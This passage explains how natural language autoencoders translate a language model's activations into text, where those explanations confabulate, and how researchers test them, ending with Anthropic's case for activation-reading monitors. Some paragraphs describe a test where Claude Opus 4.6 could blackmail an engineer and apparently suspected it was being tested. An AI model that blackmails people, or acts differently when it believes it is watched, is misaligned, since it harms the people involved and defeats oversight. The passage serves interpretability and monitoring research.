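Some newer tools describe activations in sentences instead of using a dictionary. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using examples with known answers. *Natural language autoencoders* do not need such answers for most of their training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds them from two copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives the activations at one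 token and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close.

The text therefore takes the place of the short list of amounts in a sparse autoencoder. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, nobody can check directly whether the text is accurate, so the researchers count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. In the versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

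A text can help with reconstruction and still be false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe a passage that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they indicate that the passage was revealing somebody's real name and roughly how that name ended.

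Lek and colleagues tested four tools that Anthropic had released. A second language model that saw only a tool's text picked the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the passage contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the text. An unsupported claim could still be true of the activations, for instance if it concerned what the model was about to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

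### How a tool could guess

The verbaliser is a language model and can draw on what it has learned about texts and AI. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught it to summarise the passage before each token. It may therefore infer the passage's subject from the activations and then write plausible thoughts for a model reading such a passage. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls a version of this problem "text inversion", in which a tool rewrites the nearby text instead of reporting anything further.

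The verbaliser could also guess from the likely output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Many people who read the first line would also guess "rabbit", so the text could seem to reveal a plan even if the verbaliser had only made the same guess. In that case, using the text to explain the rhyme would only restate a prediction of it.

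Several tests can help to tell a reading of the model's state from a guess:

- **Compare similar passages.** "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share a topic and nearly all their words. If the tool's text contains only the topic, it will not help anyone to say who lent the book. Lek and colleagues found that, early in the main training, the correct answer to such questions became roughly 3 to 11 times as probable with the right passage's text as with the text for a similar passage. This rules out a guess from the topic alone, but not a rewriting of the passage.
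- **Exchange the activations.** *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate concepts fixed and replaces the activations with those from another source. If the ranking of the candidates stays the same, it did not come from the activations.
- **Hide the answer.** *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The tools had been trained on the original models, not on these copies. They stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, so they were not just copying nearby text. They might still have guessed the word from the hints. To check, a researcher could run the same hints through the original model, which has no secret, and see whether the tool says "moon" as often.
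- **Edit the text.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the verbaliser's text, and used the reconstructor to turn the change into a steering direction. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

The edit might have worked only because the new text contained the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions indicated that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text produced a direction that led to odd answers more often than a random direction did. The edited text did not have to name the answer, so this is better evidence that the text captured something that influences the model's choice.

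Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, the model's output did not mention suspecting a test, but the verbaliser's text did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it. The verbaliser's text mentioned suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. A verbaliser that only recognised artificial-looking passages would give the same results. They also steered the model's awareness of being tested, which changes the activations without changing the prompt. This is a stronger check, but the verbaliser's text may only reflect the direction they added.

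A researcher could make a direct comparison by giving another language model the whole passage, without the activations, and asking it what the first model was thinking. If its answers predicted behaviour as well as the tool's text did, the activations would have added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their main evaluations. Those evaluations show that the tool's text becomes more informative with training, but they do not show that it contains anything a good reader of the prompt would miss.

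*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a small separate model, Qwen3 4B, decoded the activations of larger models better than verbalisers matched to those models did. A tool's success at decoding activations therefore does not show that a model has special insight into its own states.

The strongest support in these studies came from outside the model, in its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the verbaliser's text referred to Russian well before the model replied in Russian and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with their answers left in the original language, and later found such data. The search could have found nothing,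 and the data were not among the observations that had suggested the explanation.

### Why Anthropic wants monitors that read activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. It now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

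A monitor that translated activations into text could be useful even if the text were partly a guess, as long as its warnings were right often enough. Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to investigate why models have misbehaved, and says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A good guess is not enough for that purpose, because the tool might infer from a record of misconduct that the model intended to deceive. If an investigator then cites that intention to explain the misconduct, the explanation is as circular as the one about the thirsty rat.
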